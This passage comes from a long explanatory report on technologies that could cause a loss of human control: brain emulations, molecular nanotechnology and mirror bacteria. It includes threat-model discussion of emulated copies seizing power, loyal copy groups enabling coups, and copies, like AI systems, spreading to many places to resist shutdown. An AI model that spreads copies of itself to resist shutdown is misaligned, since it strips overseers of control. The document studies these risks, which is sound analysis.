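However, the model did not include the nerve cord, which controls the legs in a real fly. Andregg acknowledged that Eon could not trace the neurons that drive the muscles and that its fly could not form long-term memories. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* explains that walking and grooming were already built into the body model, and the connectome only switched them on. The foundation's purpose is to promote emulation, so it has no incentive to belittle it. Two days after the announcement, Eon Systems' *How the Eon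 Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) called the fly "still very much a work-in-progress". Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, concedes in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that it is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues responded with *The digital sphinx*, a deliberately absurd experiment. They connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly's body. Worms have no legs, so the team added artificial neural networks to translate between the worm's brain and the fly's senses and muscles. They trained these networks with reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for getting closer to a target, until the body walked convincingly like a fly.

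Training changed only the translating networks, not the worm's neurons, and those networks could turn almost any sufficiently rich activity into steps. Realistic walking is therefore very weak evidence that a model reproduces a fly's brain, because a model with a worm's brain can produce it too.

Reviewers for the journal eLife pointed out that the team had not tested a random network or a shuffled connectome in place of the worm's brain, although the paper asserts that a random one would work equally well. Worms crawl by rhythmic bending, so their circuits may have supplied a real rhythm that training adapted to legs. The method might fail for a task such as navigating by sight. It is also unclear how closely the sphinx resembles Eon's fly. The Transmitter reports that Eon, too, used reinforcement learning, while Carboncopies Foundation describes fixed routines, but in both accounts something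 other than the connectome moved the legs.

In February, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* that a controller with the fly's own wiring had learned to move a fly's body by the same kind of training. To show that the wiring matters, this controller has to outperform controllers given the same training but with shuffled wiring or wiring from another species.

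A better test would look for activity that nobody trained the model to produce. When a living fly turns, a patch of activity moves around a ring of neurons and tracks the fly's heading. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* proposes checking for this internal compass. Researchers could also check whether a copy of a particular fly remembered something that fly had learned. Eon's model could not pass that test because it had no individual fly's memories.

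### When a human emulation could arrive

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later, between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

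Even the optimistic budget assumes further breakthroughs that bring the cost of mapping well below $100 billion, which is roughly what Schons's own extrapolation from mouse costs gives for the first human connectome alone.

In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom thought a human emulation should be possible before mid-century if models of neurons' electrical behaviour were detailed enough. Schons's optimistic date, given eighteen years later, is almost the same, so the field may be roughly on schedule. Zanichelli and colleagues also find that the data rate of neural recordings has grown about a hundredfold since the roadmap. But it is still unclear whether electrical models are enough. If an emulation also needs detailed chemistry, as learning suggests it does, a date before 2050 looks much too early.

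The Allen Institute also describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away", but this estimate is not independent, because one of the institute's investigators co-wrote the 2025 report. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so a large increase in funding could bring the date forward. AI could help trace neurons and fit models, but Schons doubts that it would speed up every stage, since preparing and imaging tissue takes some time regardless of software.

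He also expects the first human emulation to be generic, assembled from many people's data and without any particular person's memories or personality. Copying a specific person would be a further step, and he gives no date for it.

### How emulations could take control

The economist Robin Hanson describes a world run by emulations in *The Age of Em* (2016). (Andregg lists both Hanson and Sandberg as advisers to Eon.) Once somebody has emulated one good worker, an employer can hire as many copies as there are computers to run them. Competition among the copies pushes wages down towards the cost of the hardware, which may be far less than a person needs to live on. People stop working and depend on investments or support from others. Hanson expects a typical emulation to think about a thousand times faster than a person and the economy to double roughly every month. If a parliament took a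 year to pass a law, emulations would experience about a thousand years in that time.

The loss of control here resembles the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which employers and governments no longer need people. But unlike obedient software, emulations would have human interests and might demand pay, property and votes. Ordinary voters would have little power whether the law gave every copy a vote or treated emulations as property. In the first case, a candidate could win an election by copying supporters. In the second, owners could copy as many workers as they wanted, and those workers would have no right to quit.

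Carl Shulman argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Ordinary organisations spend heavily on supervision and contracts because their members want different things. Copies recently made from the same person would need less of both because they would still want almost the same things. If they also accepted deletion when their work was done, the group could reuse their hardware. It could replace disloyal members with earlier saved versions. Shulman thought such groups might override human values, though they could also make it easier to solve global coordination problems.

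Like an automated army, these groups would make a coup easier, because a plotter could fill every position with copies of one person already known to obey. Nobody would need to solve the problem of giving AI the right goals, because the copies would start with the original's loyalties.

An emulated ruler would not age, and so could also avoid Caplan's problem of succession. If the ruler's views softened, a saved copy could take over. Andregg presents similar properties as benefits. He wants uploaded people to be free from death, "editable" and fast enough to keep up with AI.

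But a dictator's copies might be the dictator's worst rivals. Each would remember having been in charge, and people who seek absolute power are seldom willing to step aside, let alone be deleted. Shulman's groups need an unusually selfless person as the template. A ruler might do better to copy a devoted subordinate, but would then still grow old. To be copied, the ruler would have to undergo a fatal scan, trusting that the copy would be faithful and that whoever ran the computers would obey it.

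### What copies would cost

Hanson's scenario depends on cheap copies, but the first ones would be expensive. A rough estimate posted online in 2026, whose author disclosed drafting it with an AI model, also comes to about 20,000 GPUs for one emulation. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour. If the emulation ran five times faster than a person, each hour of human work would cost $8,000, about 40 times as much as a professional paid $200 an hour.

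Much higher speeds would be difficult to reach, however much money was spent. A detailed model has to update its neurons about every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and the processors have to exchange results before the next update. At a thousand times human speed, each update would have to finish in a tenth of a microsecond, which is less than the round-trip time for a message between two machines in a data centre. Hanson's thousandfold speed would therefore require very different hardware or a much simpler model of the brain.

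The table shows what would happen if simpler models needed fewer processors. The price is still $2 an hour and the speed is still five times human, with an assumed 100 million GPUs available worldwide.

| GPUs per emulation | Cost per hour of human work | Emulations that could run at once |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $8,000 | 5,000 |
| 2,000 | $800 | 50,000 |
| 200 | $80 | 500,000 |
| 20 | $8 | 5 million |

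In the first row, all the world's processors together would support about as many emulations as a small town has people. These emulations might include brilliant scientists or officials, but they could not replace a national workforce. In the last row, copies would cost less than most employees in rich countries, and Hanson's economic analysis would begin to apply.

Prices will also change before anyone can build an emulation. If the cost of computing halved every two and a half years until 2048, the $8,000 hour would fall to about $18, even with no simplification of the model. If it halved only every five years, the hour would still cost about $380. The slower rate may be more realistic because the main constraint is memory. Today's high costs are a good reason to expect little from emulation in the next decade, but a much weaker guide to the late 2040s.

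If AGI came first, it would probably make emulated labour uneconomic. The 20,000 GPUs needed to run one emulation could run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model, so few employers would choose the emulation if AI could do the same work. AGI would do less to reduce the danger from coups and dictators, because a ruler might still pay almost anything for subordinates who were certain to obey, or for a way to go on ruling after death.

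Emulations that needed less hardware would also make a loss of control harder to reverse, because they, like AI systems, could keep copies in more places. People might also hesitate to shut down emulations they regarded as human beings, since deleting the last copy would be close to killing someone. That reluctance could protect an emulated ruler even if other people controlled the power supply.

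## Molecular nanotechnology

People can copy an AI system or an emulation only onto computers that already exist. Molecular nanotechnology might remove that limit, because its machines could build more machines, molecule by molecule. The engineer K. Eric Drexler described the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* and set out the physics in *Nanosystems* in 1992. Nobody has built such a system, and scientists disagree about whether anyone could.

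Most of what companies and governments call nanotechnology is different from what Drexler proposed. Carbon nanotubes, for example, are very small structures, but they do not build anything. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) notes that the American government budgeted over $1.5 billion for nanotechnology that year, but that nobody was running a focused programme to develop Drexler's version.

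### How it would work

Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and wait for them to collide. Drexler's machines would instead hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot so that it bonds there. They would have to control its position to within about a tenth of a nanometre, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom.

In *Engines of Creation*, tiny mobile machines called assemblers do this work. Drexler later focused on a desktop "nanofactory", in which rows of fixed devices would attach molecules to small parts and larger machinery would join those parts into bigger ones. The factory would take in simple compounds of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen and follow a data file, much as a 3D printer does.

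The scheme needs an enormous number of devices. *Nanosystems* proposes that each device could perform a million operations a second, and that a factory could make a one-kilogram object in less than three hours. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If every operation added one atom, a single device would take more than a trillion years to build the object, and finishing in three hours would require about five quadrillion devices.

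*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) gives the size of Drexler's molecular arm as 4 million atoms. Five quadrillion such arms would weigh less than half a gram, not counting their supports, power supply and controls. But the only practical way to make that many arms is to have earlier arms build them. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) therefore describes a factory that contains many small fabricators and should be able to duplicate itself.

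### The arithmetic of grey goo

Drexler illustrated replication with a single machine floating in a bottle of chemicals. It makes a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds, then both machines make copies, and so on. After t seconds:

number of machines = 2^(t / 1,000)

Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which allows 36 doublings of 1,000 seconds each and produces about 69 billion machines. The table continues the calculation on the assumption that each machine has the mass of the smallest replicator Freitas thinks plausible, which contains about 70 million atoms.

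| Time | Doublings | Machines | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 69 billion | 0.1 milligrams |
| 20 hours | 72 | 4.7 × 10²¹ | 8 tonnes |
| About 30 hours | 109 | 6.5 × 10³² | 1.1 trillion tonnes |

The machines' final mass would roughly equal that of all the carbon in living things. After ten hours they would form a barely visible speck, and half of the final mass would appear in the last 17 minutes.

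Replicators in a bottle would run out of chemicals long before this. Drexler warned that in the open, tough replicators that could feed on almost anything might spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. He called this the grey goo problem, meaning that the machines could outcompete living things without having any value themselves, whether or not they were grey or gooey.

### What the sum leaves out

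Freitas, who then worked at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, calculated what would slow the replicators down.

Self-replicating machines would first have to reach the material they consume. If the wind carried them at ten metres a second from a single release site, they would need about a month to cover the Earth. If an attacker released them from a million evenly spaced sites, they would need 40 minutes.

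Replicators would also need energy and the right materials. Rock contains very little usable energy, so they would have to get most of their fuel from living matter, which could also supply their carbon. Other elements might run short. Sulphur, for example, makes up 4% to 8% of the weight of the machine parts that Drexler and others have designed, but only 0.2% of the human body. A sulphur shortage could make copying up to 41 times slower, though designers might avoid this by choosing other materials.

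Waste heat is a harder limit. Freitas assumes that making a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules, roughly six times the energy in a kilogram of sugar. If the last doubling took only 1,000 seconds, the heat would raise the Earth's surface to about 1,700°C and burn the material the replicators needed. They would therefore have to slow down early. If they kept the average surface temperature at 27°C, the slowdown would begin once they had converted about 0.001% of the world's living matter, and the remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months.

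Freitas estimates that replicators would take about 20 months to consume the biosphere if they warmed the Earth by only about 4°C, which is near the threshold at which climate scientists would notice immediately. Replicators working slowly enough to avoid detection by heat would take many years. Inspectors could still find them by sampling soil and water. Plants would also partly grow back, and Freitas estimates that the replicators would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter each year to outpace this regrowth.

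These figures make Drexler's "matter of days" look very unlikely for replicators that eat the biosphere, but they depend on how much heat the machines produce. Drexler thinks much more efficient chemistry could release a thousandth as much heat, in which case the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water in living things. Nobody has a design that efficient, so the limit is set by foreseeable engineering, not the laws of physics.

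Replicators could also do enormous harm without consuming the biosphere. Freitas considers solar-powered machines that float in the air and build copies of themselves from atmospheric gases. If they had already spread evenly, they could block out sunlight in two days, with only three and a half hours between 1% dimming and full darkness. Better dust monitors might give about 14 hours' warning. Freitas proposes lifting 88 kilograms of defensive machines into the air at each of a million sites. They would spread a fine net over the whole planet and sweep the air in about a day. This could work only if the defensive machines had been built beforehand.

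Freitas and Bostrom disagree about whether defenders would have the advantage. Freitas expects they would, because they can stockpile machines in advance, those machines do not have to hide or replicate, and breaking a replicator takes less effort than copying one. Bostrom thinks a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to build than a worldwide defence, so the world would be vulnerable for a time. Both could be right if Freitas is describing a world that has already prepared and Bostrom is describing the years before.

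A thorough defence against malicious replicators could itself threaten people's control over their society. Freitas imagines about 10²¹ microscopic monitors that would catch such replicators early by examining every plant and animal cell on Earth roughly once a year. Whoever commanded the monitors would have machines inside everybody's body. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* argues that trying to block research instead would fail, and would mainly delay the responsible groups who might otherwise develop defences.

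### From accidents to deliberate misuse

In 2004, Phoenix and Drexler published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which changed the argument about grey goo. According to Drexler's (2004) *You have been 'grey gooed'*, the paper's message was that systems without self-replicating machines would be simpler and more efficient. A nanofactory could still make the parts of another nanofactory, but manufacturers would supply it with purified chemicals and power, and none of its machinery would have to survive outside. A free-living replicator would have to find and digest many kinds of food, move around and carry its own instructions, all of which would be useless in a factory.

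Such a machine is therefore unlikely to arise by accident. Freitas had already concluded that replicators able to consume the biosphere would take a long, deliberate effort to build. Bostrom adds that engineers could make a replicator depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild, or design it so that almost any mutation would disable it. But he warns that armed forces may not accept such precautions. A state might even make its weapons somewhat uncontrollable to frighten its enemies.

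Somebody could still build free-living replicators as a weapon. According to Open Philanthropy, Phoenix thinks someone will probably try eventually. But he and Drexler consider other dangers more likely and expect them much sooner. Drexler complained that talk of grey goo had diverted attention from competition between states.

### Factories and the balance of power

Nanofactories could make weapons quickly and cheaply from common materials. Open Philanthropy's main examples are new kinds of drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium. Engineers could also test designs faster, because a factory could make each new part on the spot.

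The advantage this gave a country would depend on how quickly its factories could multiply. The table shows how long one kilogram of factory would take to grow to a million tonnes, which requires 30 doublings. It uses Freitas's figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram.

| Time for each doubling | Time to reach a million tonnes | Power needed for the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 seconds | 3.5 days | 5,000 gigawatts |
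| 3 days | 3 months | 200 gigawatts |
| 30 days | 2.5 years | 20 gigawatts |

The first row uses the speed that Drexler proposes in *Nanosystems*. Freitas's figures imply that humanity generated about 10,000 gigawatts in 2000, and growing this fast would take half of that. The second row is more realistic. It matches the minimum speed for what *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (Snodin, 2022) calls "consequential" atomically precise manufacturing. A large country might be able to supply the power. At this speed, a country that started a month before its rival would have about a thousand times as much factory capacity until it ran short of power or materials.

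A lead that grew this quickly could upset nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side believing that it could retaliate after an attack. A country with vast numbers of cheap drones and interceptors might think it could destroy an enemy's missiles or stop them in flight. The enemy would have a reason to strike before it lost the ability to retaliate. Bostrom reports an argument that the incentives to build up arms and to strike first would be stronger with molecular manufacturing than they were with nuclear weapons. Phoenix suggested that one country might use force to keep another from acquiring the technology.

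A war could destroy a society without leaving anyone in permanent control, and would cause an irreversible loss of control only if one country won and then prevented every later challenge. A lead in weapons may not be enough. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and it did not take over the world. But bombs can only threaten or destroy, while nanofactories could also make the surveillance devices and armed drones needed to occupy other countries. Unless AI ran the occupying force, it would still need people who could refuse orders, so nanofactories would be much more dangerous in a state that had already automated its army and police.

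Wider access would create the opposite problem, because a small group might be able to mass-produce weapons. Drexler suggests building factories that can make only a limited range of products, excluding weapons. This might restrain ordinary buyers but would do little to restrain a government that made its own factories. Snodin also sees a possible benefit, since states might replace nuclear and biological weapons with ones that were more useful to them and less likely to end civilisation. He is unsure whether the technology would be good or bad overall.

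### The six questions

Free-living replicators and nanofactories pose different dangers, so the six questions have different answers for each.

| Question | Free-living replicators | Nanofactories |
|---|---|---|
| Is it physically possible? | Disputed | Disputed, but easier than a free-living replicator |
| When could it arrive? | Probably after nanofactories | Unlikely before 2040 |
| Does it pursue goals of its own? | No | No |
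| Can it copy itself or spread? | Yes | It can make copies if somebody supplies power and materials |
| Does it act faster than people can respond? | Possibly | Production could outpace negotiations |
| Can people withdraw it afterwards? | Perhaps, with defences built in advance | Yes, but rivals would have reasons to keep theirs |

A replicator, like a bacterium, has no political aims and would not invent a new strategy when people fought back. It would cause extinction if it consumed the biosphere, but if people contained it, their institutions might recover. The owners of nanofactories, however, might have political aims and could use the factories to stay in power.

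### The Drexler–Smalley dispute

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In a 2001 article in Scientific American, Smalley raised two objections to assemblers. The first, which he called the problem of fat fingers, was that a chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms, and a machine that controlled them all would need more "fingers" than could fit in so small a space. The second was that the fingers would be sticky, because an atom might bond to the finger holding it and not come off.

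The two men continued the argument in Chemical & Engineering News in 2003. Drexler replied that his machines would not have such fingers. The machines would bring one reactive molecule into contact with another, and ordinary chemical forces would complete the reaction. Enzymes already work without controlling every atom separately, as do ribosomes, the structures in cells that make proteins.

Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work in water and so cannot make materials such as steel or a silicon crystal. To work without water, Drexler's machines would need a new kind of chemistry that nobody had demonstrated. Drexler said that mechanical positioning would provide it.

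Smalley's first objections are strongest against a machine that picks up single atoms and can build anything. Drexler rejects that idea. He calls building "atom by atom" an inaccurate popular description, and as early as 1986 he wrote that assemblers could not build everything. The ribosome also shows that a molecular machine can assemble molecules into a precise product. But Smalley was right that we can infer little from the ribosome about a fast, dry factory that makes many different things.

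Later reviews did not settle the matter. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society reported that it had found no evidence for such machines in peer-reviewed work. The report covered the subject only briefly, and Open Philanthropy thinks it mostly addressed the older idea of assemblers. The US National Academy of Sciences looked more closely in 2006. It identified no specific mistake in Drexler's calculations but said that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such factories might be. It recommended funding experiments.

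Two physicists whom Open Philanthropy consulted had narrower doubts. Philip Moriarty thought the method might work for only a limited range of materials. Richard Jones could not see how engineers would get from soft machines made of biological molecules to the hard ones Drexler wants, but he could not rule it out.

Snodin, who has a relevant doctorate, gives a 50% chance that a complex, fast system of Drexler's kind is possible in principle. He gives a 5% to 25% chance to one that could also make a wide range of excellent products cheaply, and 20% to 70% to advanced nanotechnology of any design with similar abilities. He describes these figures as unstable personal guesses, but the wide ranges fairly reflect the evidence, since critics have not shown that the technology is impossible and supporters have not demonstrated the crucial steps.

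### What laboratories can do

Researchers are approaching the problem from two directions. The "hard" path uses scanning probe microscopes, which have a tip sharp enough to move individual atoms. In 1989, IBM researchers used one to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. Snodin wrote in 2022 that this kind of manipulation did not seem to have improved much since. He guessed that the world was spending $10 million to $100 million a year on work aimed fairly directly at advanced nanotechnology, mostly on the hard path at Zyvex and in a project at the Canadian Bank Note company.

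The "soft" path, which Drexler prefers, starts with biological molecules that fold or assemble themselves. In DNA origami, researchers choose DNA sequences that fold into a planned shape. Protein designers do something similar with chains of amino acids. One of them, David Baker, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two developers of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes.

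Drexler's next step would be a molecular 3D printer that worked in liquid. Light signals would move its printing head about a nanometre at a time, and the head would expose chosen places on a surface so that molecules in the liquid could attach there. The printer would be too floppy to position small molecules accurately, but it would be used to make better machines, which would then make stiffer ones. Using a protein structure to position molecules for assembly may be the first step on this path, but nobody had done it when Snodin wrote.

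Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, considered the technology to be still in its early stages. They found that it was used mostly in specialised fields and that researchers had not formed a unified discipline.

That assessment predates the laboratory work of 2025 and 2026, and protein design in particular may have advanced since then. New proteins may be excellent parts for early machines, but even a large advance in designing them would leave most of the work undone. Engineers would still have to build machines that assemble other molecules by position, make those machines from stiff materials, get them to work without water, reduce their errors, and join enormous numbers of them into a factory that can copy itself.

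### When it might arrive

Drexler and Phoenix gave the shortest timelines in Open Philanthropy's 2015 review. They thought a form of the technology powerful enough to change society might be possible within ten years, given substantial investment and agreement on how to build it. The technology did not arrive in that time, but the prediction was conditional, and Snodin's account suggests that the investment did not come. Moriarty, Jones and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who advised Open Philanthropy, expected the technology to take longer. Marblestone thought grey goo was unlikely to be a risk for decades at least.

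Drexler blames slow progress on disagreement about whether the technology is possible and how to develop it, while Jones thinks the science is simply hard. If Drexler is right, a well-funded programme could shorten the timeline considerably. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would make the field grow significantly, but the problem might be just as hard for a larger field.

Snodin's median date for advanced nanotechnology is 2110, assuming that it is possible. He guessed that researchers had come about 10% of the way in 35 years. At that pace the rest would take 315 years, so arrival by 2110 would require progress more than three times as fast. Without assuming that the technology is possible, he gives a 4% to 5% chance that it will arrive by 2040. He gives a 1% or 2% chance that it will arrive by then and before AI transforms the world, since AI might do much of the research.

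These are one person's rough estimates, and he stresses how little he trusts them. They are still more useful than Drexler and Phoenix's figure of ten years, because they allow for the slow progress so far and the possibility that the technology will never work. They suggest that molecular nanotechnology is unlikely to cause a loss of control in the next decade or so, unless advanced AI develops it.

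There would probably be time to prepare. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* says warning signs will very likely appear first, such as companies forming to work on the technology. The experts Open Philanthropy interviewed agreed that a sudden jump in dangerous abilities would be extremely unlikely to surprise anyone following the field closely. They made an exception for a secret government programme like the Manhattan Project, but disagreed about how plausible that was.

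## Mirror bacteria and other engineered organisms

Nobody has built a mechanical self-replicator, but living things already copy themselves, and people often cannot remove a species once it has spread. A fungus that reached the United States on imported trees around 1900 killed several billion American chestnuts, and it is still there. The loss was permanent, yet Americans kept electing governments and passing laws. An organism that people cannot remove therefore doesn't necessarily threaten their control over society. Mirror bacteria are a harder case, because some biologists fear they could do to a large share of all species what the fungus did to the chestnut.

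### What mirror life is

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Both forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, but neither can be rotated to match the other, a property called chirality. Known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components. A mirror organism would consist entirely of the opposite forms. It could function as well as its natural counterpart, but its molecules would fit poorly with those of other living things.

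Evolution could not produce a mirror bacterium, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse every molecule at once. A laboratory might eventually make one. Researchers already make individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body is slow to break them down. These molecules cannot reproduce, and the WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) does not treat them as a focus of concern. Some scientists wanted to make synthetic mirror cells, and in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants totalling nearly $4 million towards that goal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025).

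### The warning of December 2024

In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, 2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria. The 38 scientists included several who had once hoped to do so. Most of the group had at first doubted that the risk was serious.

Their main concern is that the immune system, which recognises bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, might fail to recognise mirror bacteria or respond too weakly. Bacteria constantly get into the body through small injuries and the lining of the gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it did not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply in the tissues until they killed their host. There is some experimental support for this concern. Immune cells normally cut foreign proteins into fragments and display them to other cells, which helps the body make antibodies.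 Mirror proteins resist the cutting and do not reliably lead to antibodies. Scientists understand the immune systems of plants and invertebrates less well, but these seem to have similar weaknesses.

In soil and water, viruses called phages and many small predators limit the numbers of ordinary bacteria. Phages could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many predators might be unable to digest it. Mirror bacteria could therefore spread like an invasive species and repeatedly expose people, animals and crops to infection. Hanks, writing for the news site The Debrief, reports that the technical report published with the article warns that this could drive vulnerable species to extinction and disrupt the ecosystems that depend on them.

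Adamala and colleagues were more confident about some of these steps than others.

| Claim | Wording in the Science article |
|---|---|
| Mirror bacteria would evade many immune defences | "likely" |
| They would escape phages and many other predators | "likely" |
| They could grow outside a laboratory | "plausible" |
| They could fatally infect a substantial fraction of plant and animal species | "cannot rule out" |
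| Drugs, resistant crops and mirror phages would be enough to stop them | "very unlikely" |

The article gives no probabilities. Michael Kay, a biochemist who co-wrote it, said the group did not have enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk, according to IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*. The worst case requires several uncertain claims to all be true, but mirror bacteria that infected fewer species could still do irreversible harm.

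Adamala and colleagues judged the first mirror cell to be at least a decade away. The Congressional Research Service says building one within ten years would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which lasted about 13 years and cost nearly $3.8 billion. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives estimates of ten to 30 years and about $500 million. The lower cost estimate may assume a slower project that benefits from other people's research. Nobody can yet build even an ordinary cell from non-living parts, so a mirror cell before the mid-2030s looks unlikely.

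### Would they really spread?

The UK Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) summarises a meeting of experts who said that the mismatch between mirror bacteria and other life might limit the bacteria's ability to harm people. Many dangerous bacteria cause disease by interacting with their host's molecules, for example to invade its cells, and a mirror bacterium might be unable to do so. The experts did not know whether this would outweigh the bacterium's advantage in evading the immune system.

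Adamala and colleagues reply that mirror bacteria might not need any special means of attack. The British experts partly agreed, comparing such bacteria to a cancer, which can harm its host simply by taking up oxygen, nutrients and space.

A lack of usable food might also limit mirror bacteria. They would struggle to use many natural sugars and proteins, and The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* acknowledges that they would start with a metabolic disadvantage. However, some nutrients have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues think there are enough of these for common bacteria to grow in many natural environments and inside hosts. Even if mirror bacteria could grow in these places, they would not necessarily outcompete the microbes already there.

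*Mirror Image Biology* (National Academies, 2026) reports that some participants at a September 2025 workshop also warned of survivorship bias. Biologists base their expectations on organisms that exist today, all of which descend from survivors. Most new forms of life may fail, as the fossil record suggests many have. This is a good reason to doubt that any given mirror bacterium would thrive, but a weaker reason to expect failure if people tried repeatedly to make a hardy one.

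Researchers could safely settle part of the dispute by exposing animals or laboratory-grown tissue to harmless mirror molecules and measuring the immune response. The ecological questions are harder, because tests on individual molecules can't show how a whole organism would compete in the wild. The Government Office for Science concludes that many of the risks will remain poorly understood unless somebody creates mirror life, which would be reckless.

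Medicine could help individual patients. The British experts thought some current antibiotics would work, while the WHO expects only a few to work and warns that the bacteria might become resistant to any treatment. Both agree that nobody could treat whole ecosystems. There is therefore a stronger case that the release would be irreversible than that it would be catastrophic.

### Is it too early for a ban?

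According to the Congressional Research Service's briefing, some researchers think it unwise to call for a moratorium before anyone has shown that mirror life is feasible or dangerous. The British experts said mirror life was "at least decades away". They also saw a possible use for mirror bacteria, which might produce some promising mirror drugs that chemists cannot yet make in large quantities.

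Governments usually watch a technology develop and adjust the rules as harms appear. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) gives the best argument that this would not work for mirror life. There may be few reliable warning signs, and containment could become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

An early, narrow ban on creating self-replicating mirror organisms would also do unusually little harm, even if the fears proved exaggerated. No industry makes mirror bacteria or depends on them, and chemists may find other ways to produce the drugs that such bacteria could make. Adamala and colleagues do not want a ban on all mirror molecules, which would sacrifice much more.

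### The response in 2025 and 2026

Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently examined the warning in 2025 and supported its key findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports less settled opinion in a poll at an event for 125 people, many of whom worked in biosafety or federal oversight. Asked how risky it would be to create mirror life, 34% of respondents answered "very" or "extremely" risky, but 36% did not know.

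Participants in the National Academies' workshop, which did not seek a consensus, disagreed about the threat from mirror bacteria and said that much of the evidence needed to assess it was missing. One suggested that creating a mirror ribosome, which could make mirror proteins, might be a red line. Others asked how many obstacles to creating mirror bacteria would remain after that step.

International bodies have mostly favoured prevention. The lawyer Alta Charo told the workshop that a draft report from UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells, though nobody could enforce it. In February 2026 the WHO said that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and had few foreseeable benefits. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, published in March, proposed a global forum to define red lines. In July, Kalra and colleagues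 urged the United States to work with China and to commit to never creating mirror life, even if it suspected another country of trying.

Some of these statements are not independent confirmations of the original warning. Two of its authors attended the British meeting, and eleven advise the fund that asked the National Academies to hold the workshop. The WHO's account also relies heavily on the Science article.

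None of the statements binds a government. Funders have more immediate influence, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several in the United States will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, but Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. Refusing to fund the research should work well while it is expensive and few laboratories can do it, but will work less well as the cost falls. It would not stop a government that wanted a weapon. Kalra and colleagues think a state might pursue mirror life if it believed, wrongly, that it could control the result.

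### Engineered pathogens and gene drives

A pathogen altered to spread between people can keep spreading without further human action once it is loose. The National Academies' workshop discussed the bird flu virus H5N1, which has killed about half of the people known to have caught it but does not pass easily from person to person. In 2011 two laboratories reported versions that could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board first recommended withholding the exact mutations from general readers, then supported publication of revised papers. Such results also cannot be withdrawn once they have circulated.

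People have occasionally eradicated a pathogen. Vaccination eliminated smallpox from the wild by 1980, largely because the virus had no animal hosts. Influenza has animal hosts, so a similar campaign against it would probably fail. Even when people can't eradicate a pathogen, most epidemics leave survivors with some immunity, and people can develop vaccines. Both defences might be weaker against mirror bacteria, and neither would protect wild plants and animals.

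A gene drive is a genetic change that nearly all of a carrier's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half. Researchers hope to use such drives against mosquitoes that carry malaria. If the drive is perfect and does its carriers no harm, an offspring lacks it only when both parents pass on the ordinary version of the gene. The ordinary version's share of the population is therefore squared in each generation:

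ordinary share after n generations = (starting share)^(2^n)

If the drive starts with 1% of the gene copies, the ordinary version falls from 99% to below 1% in nine generations. That would take less than a year in an insect that breeds every month, but more than two centuries in humans. Real drives would spread less smoothly, because they can weaken their carriers and populations can evolve resistance.

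Charo described an American military research programme, Safe Genes, that aims to build in ways to stop, slow or reverse a gene drive. A second drive might overwrite the first but would leave its own genes behind. Even a successful reversal might not bring back a species that had died out.

| Organism | Can it spread unaided? | Can people withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror bacteria | Possibly, through many species and habitats | Almost certainly not, once established |
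| Engineered pathogens | Yes, if they pass easily between hosts | Rarely, though immunity and vaccines can limit the harm |
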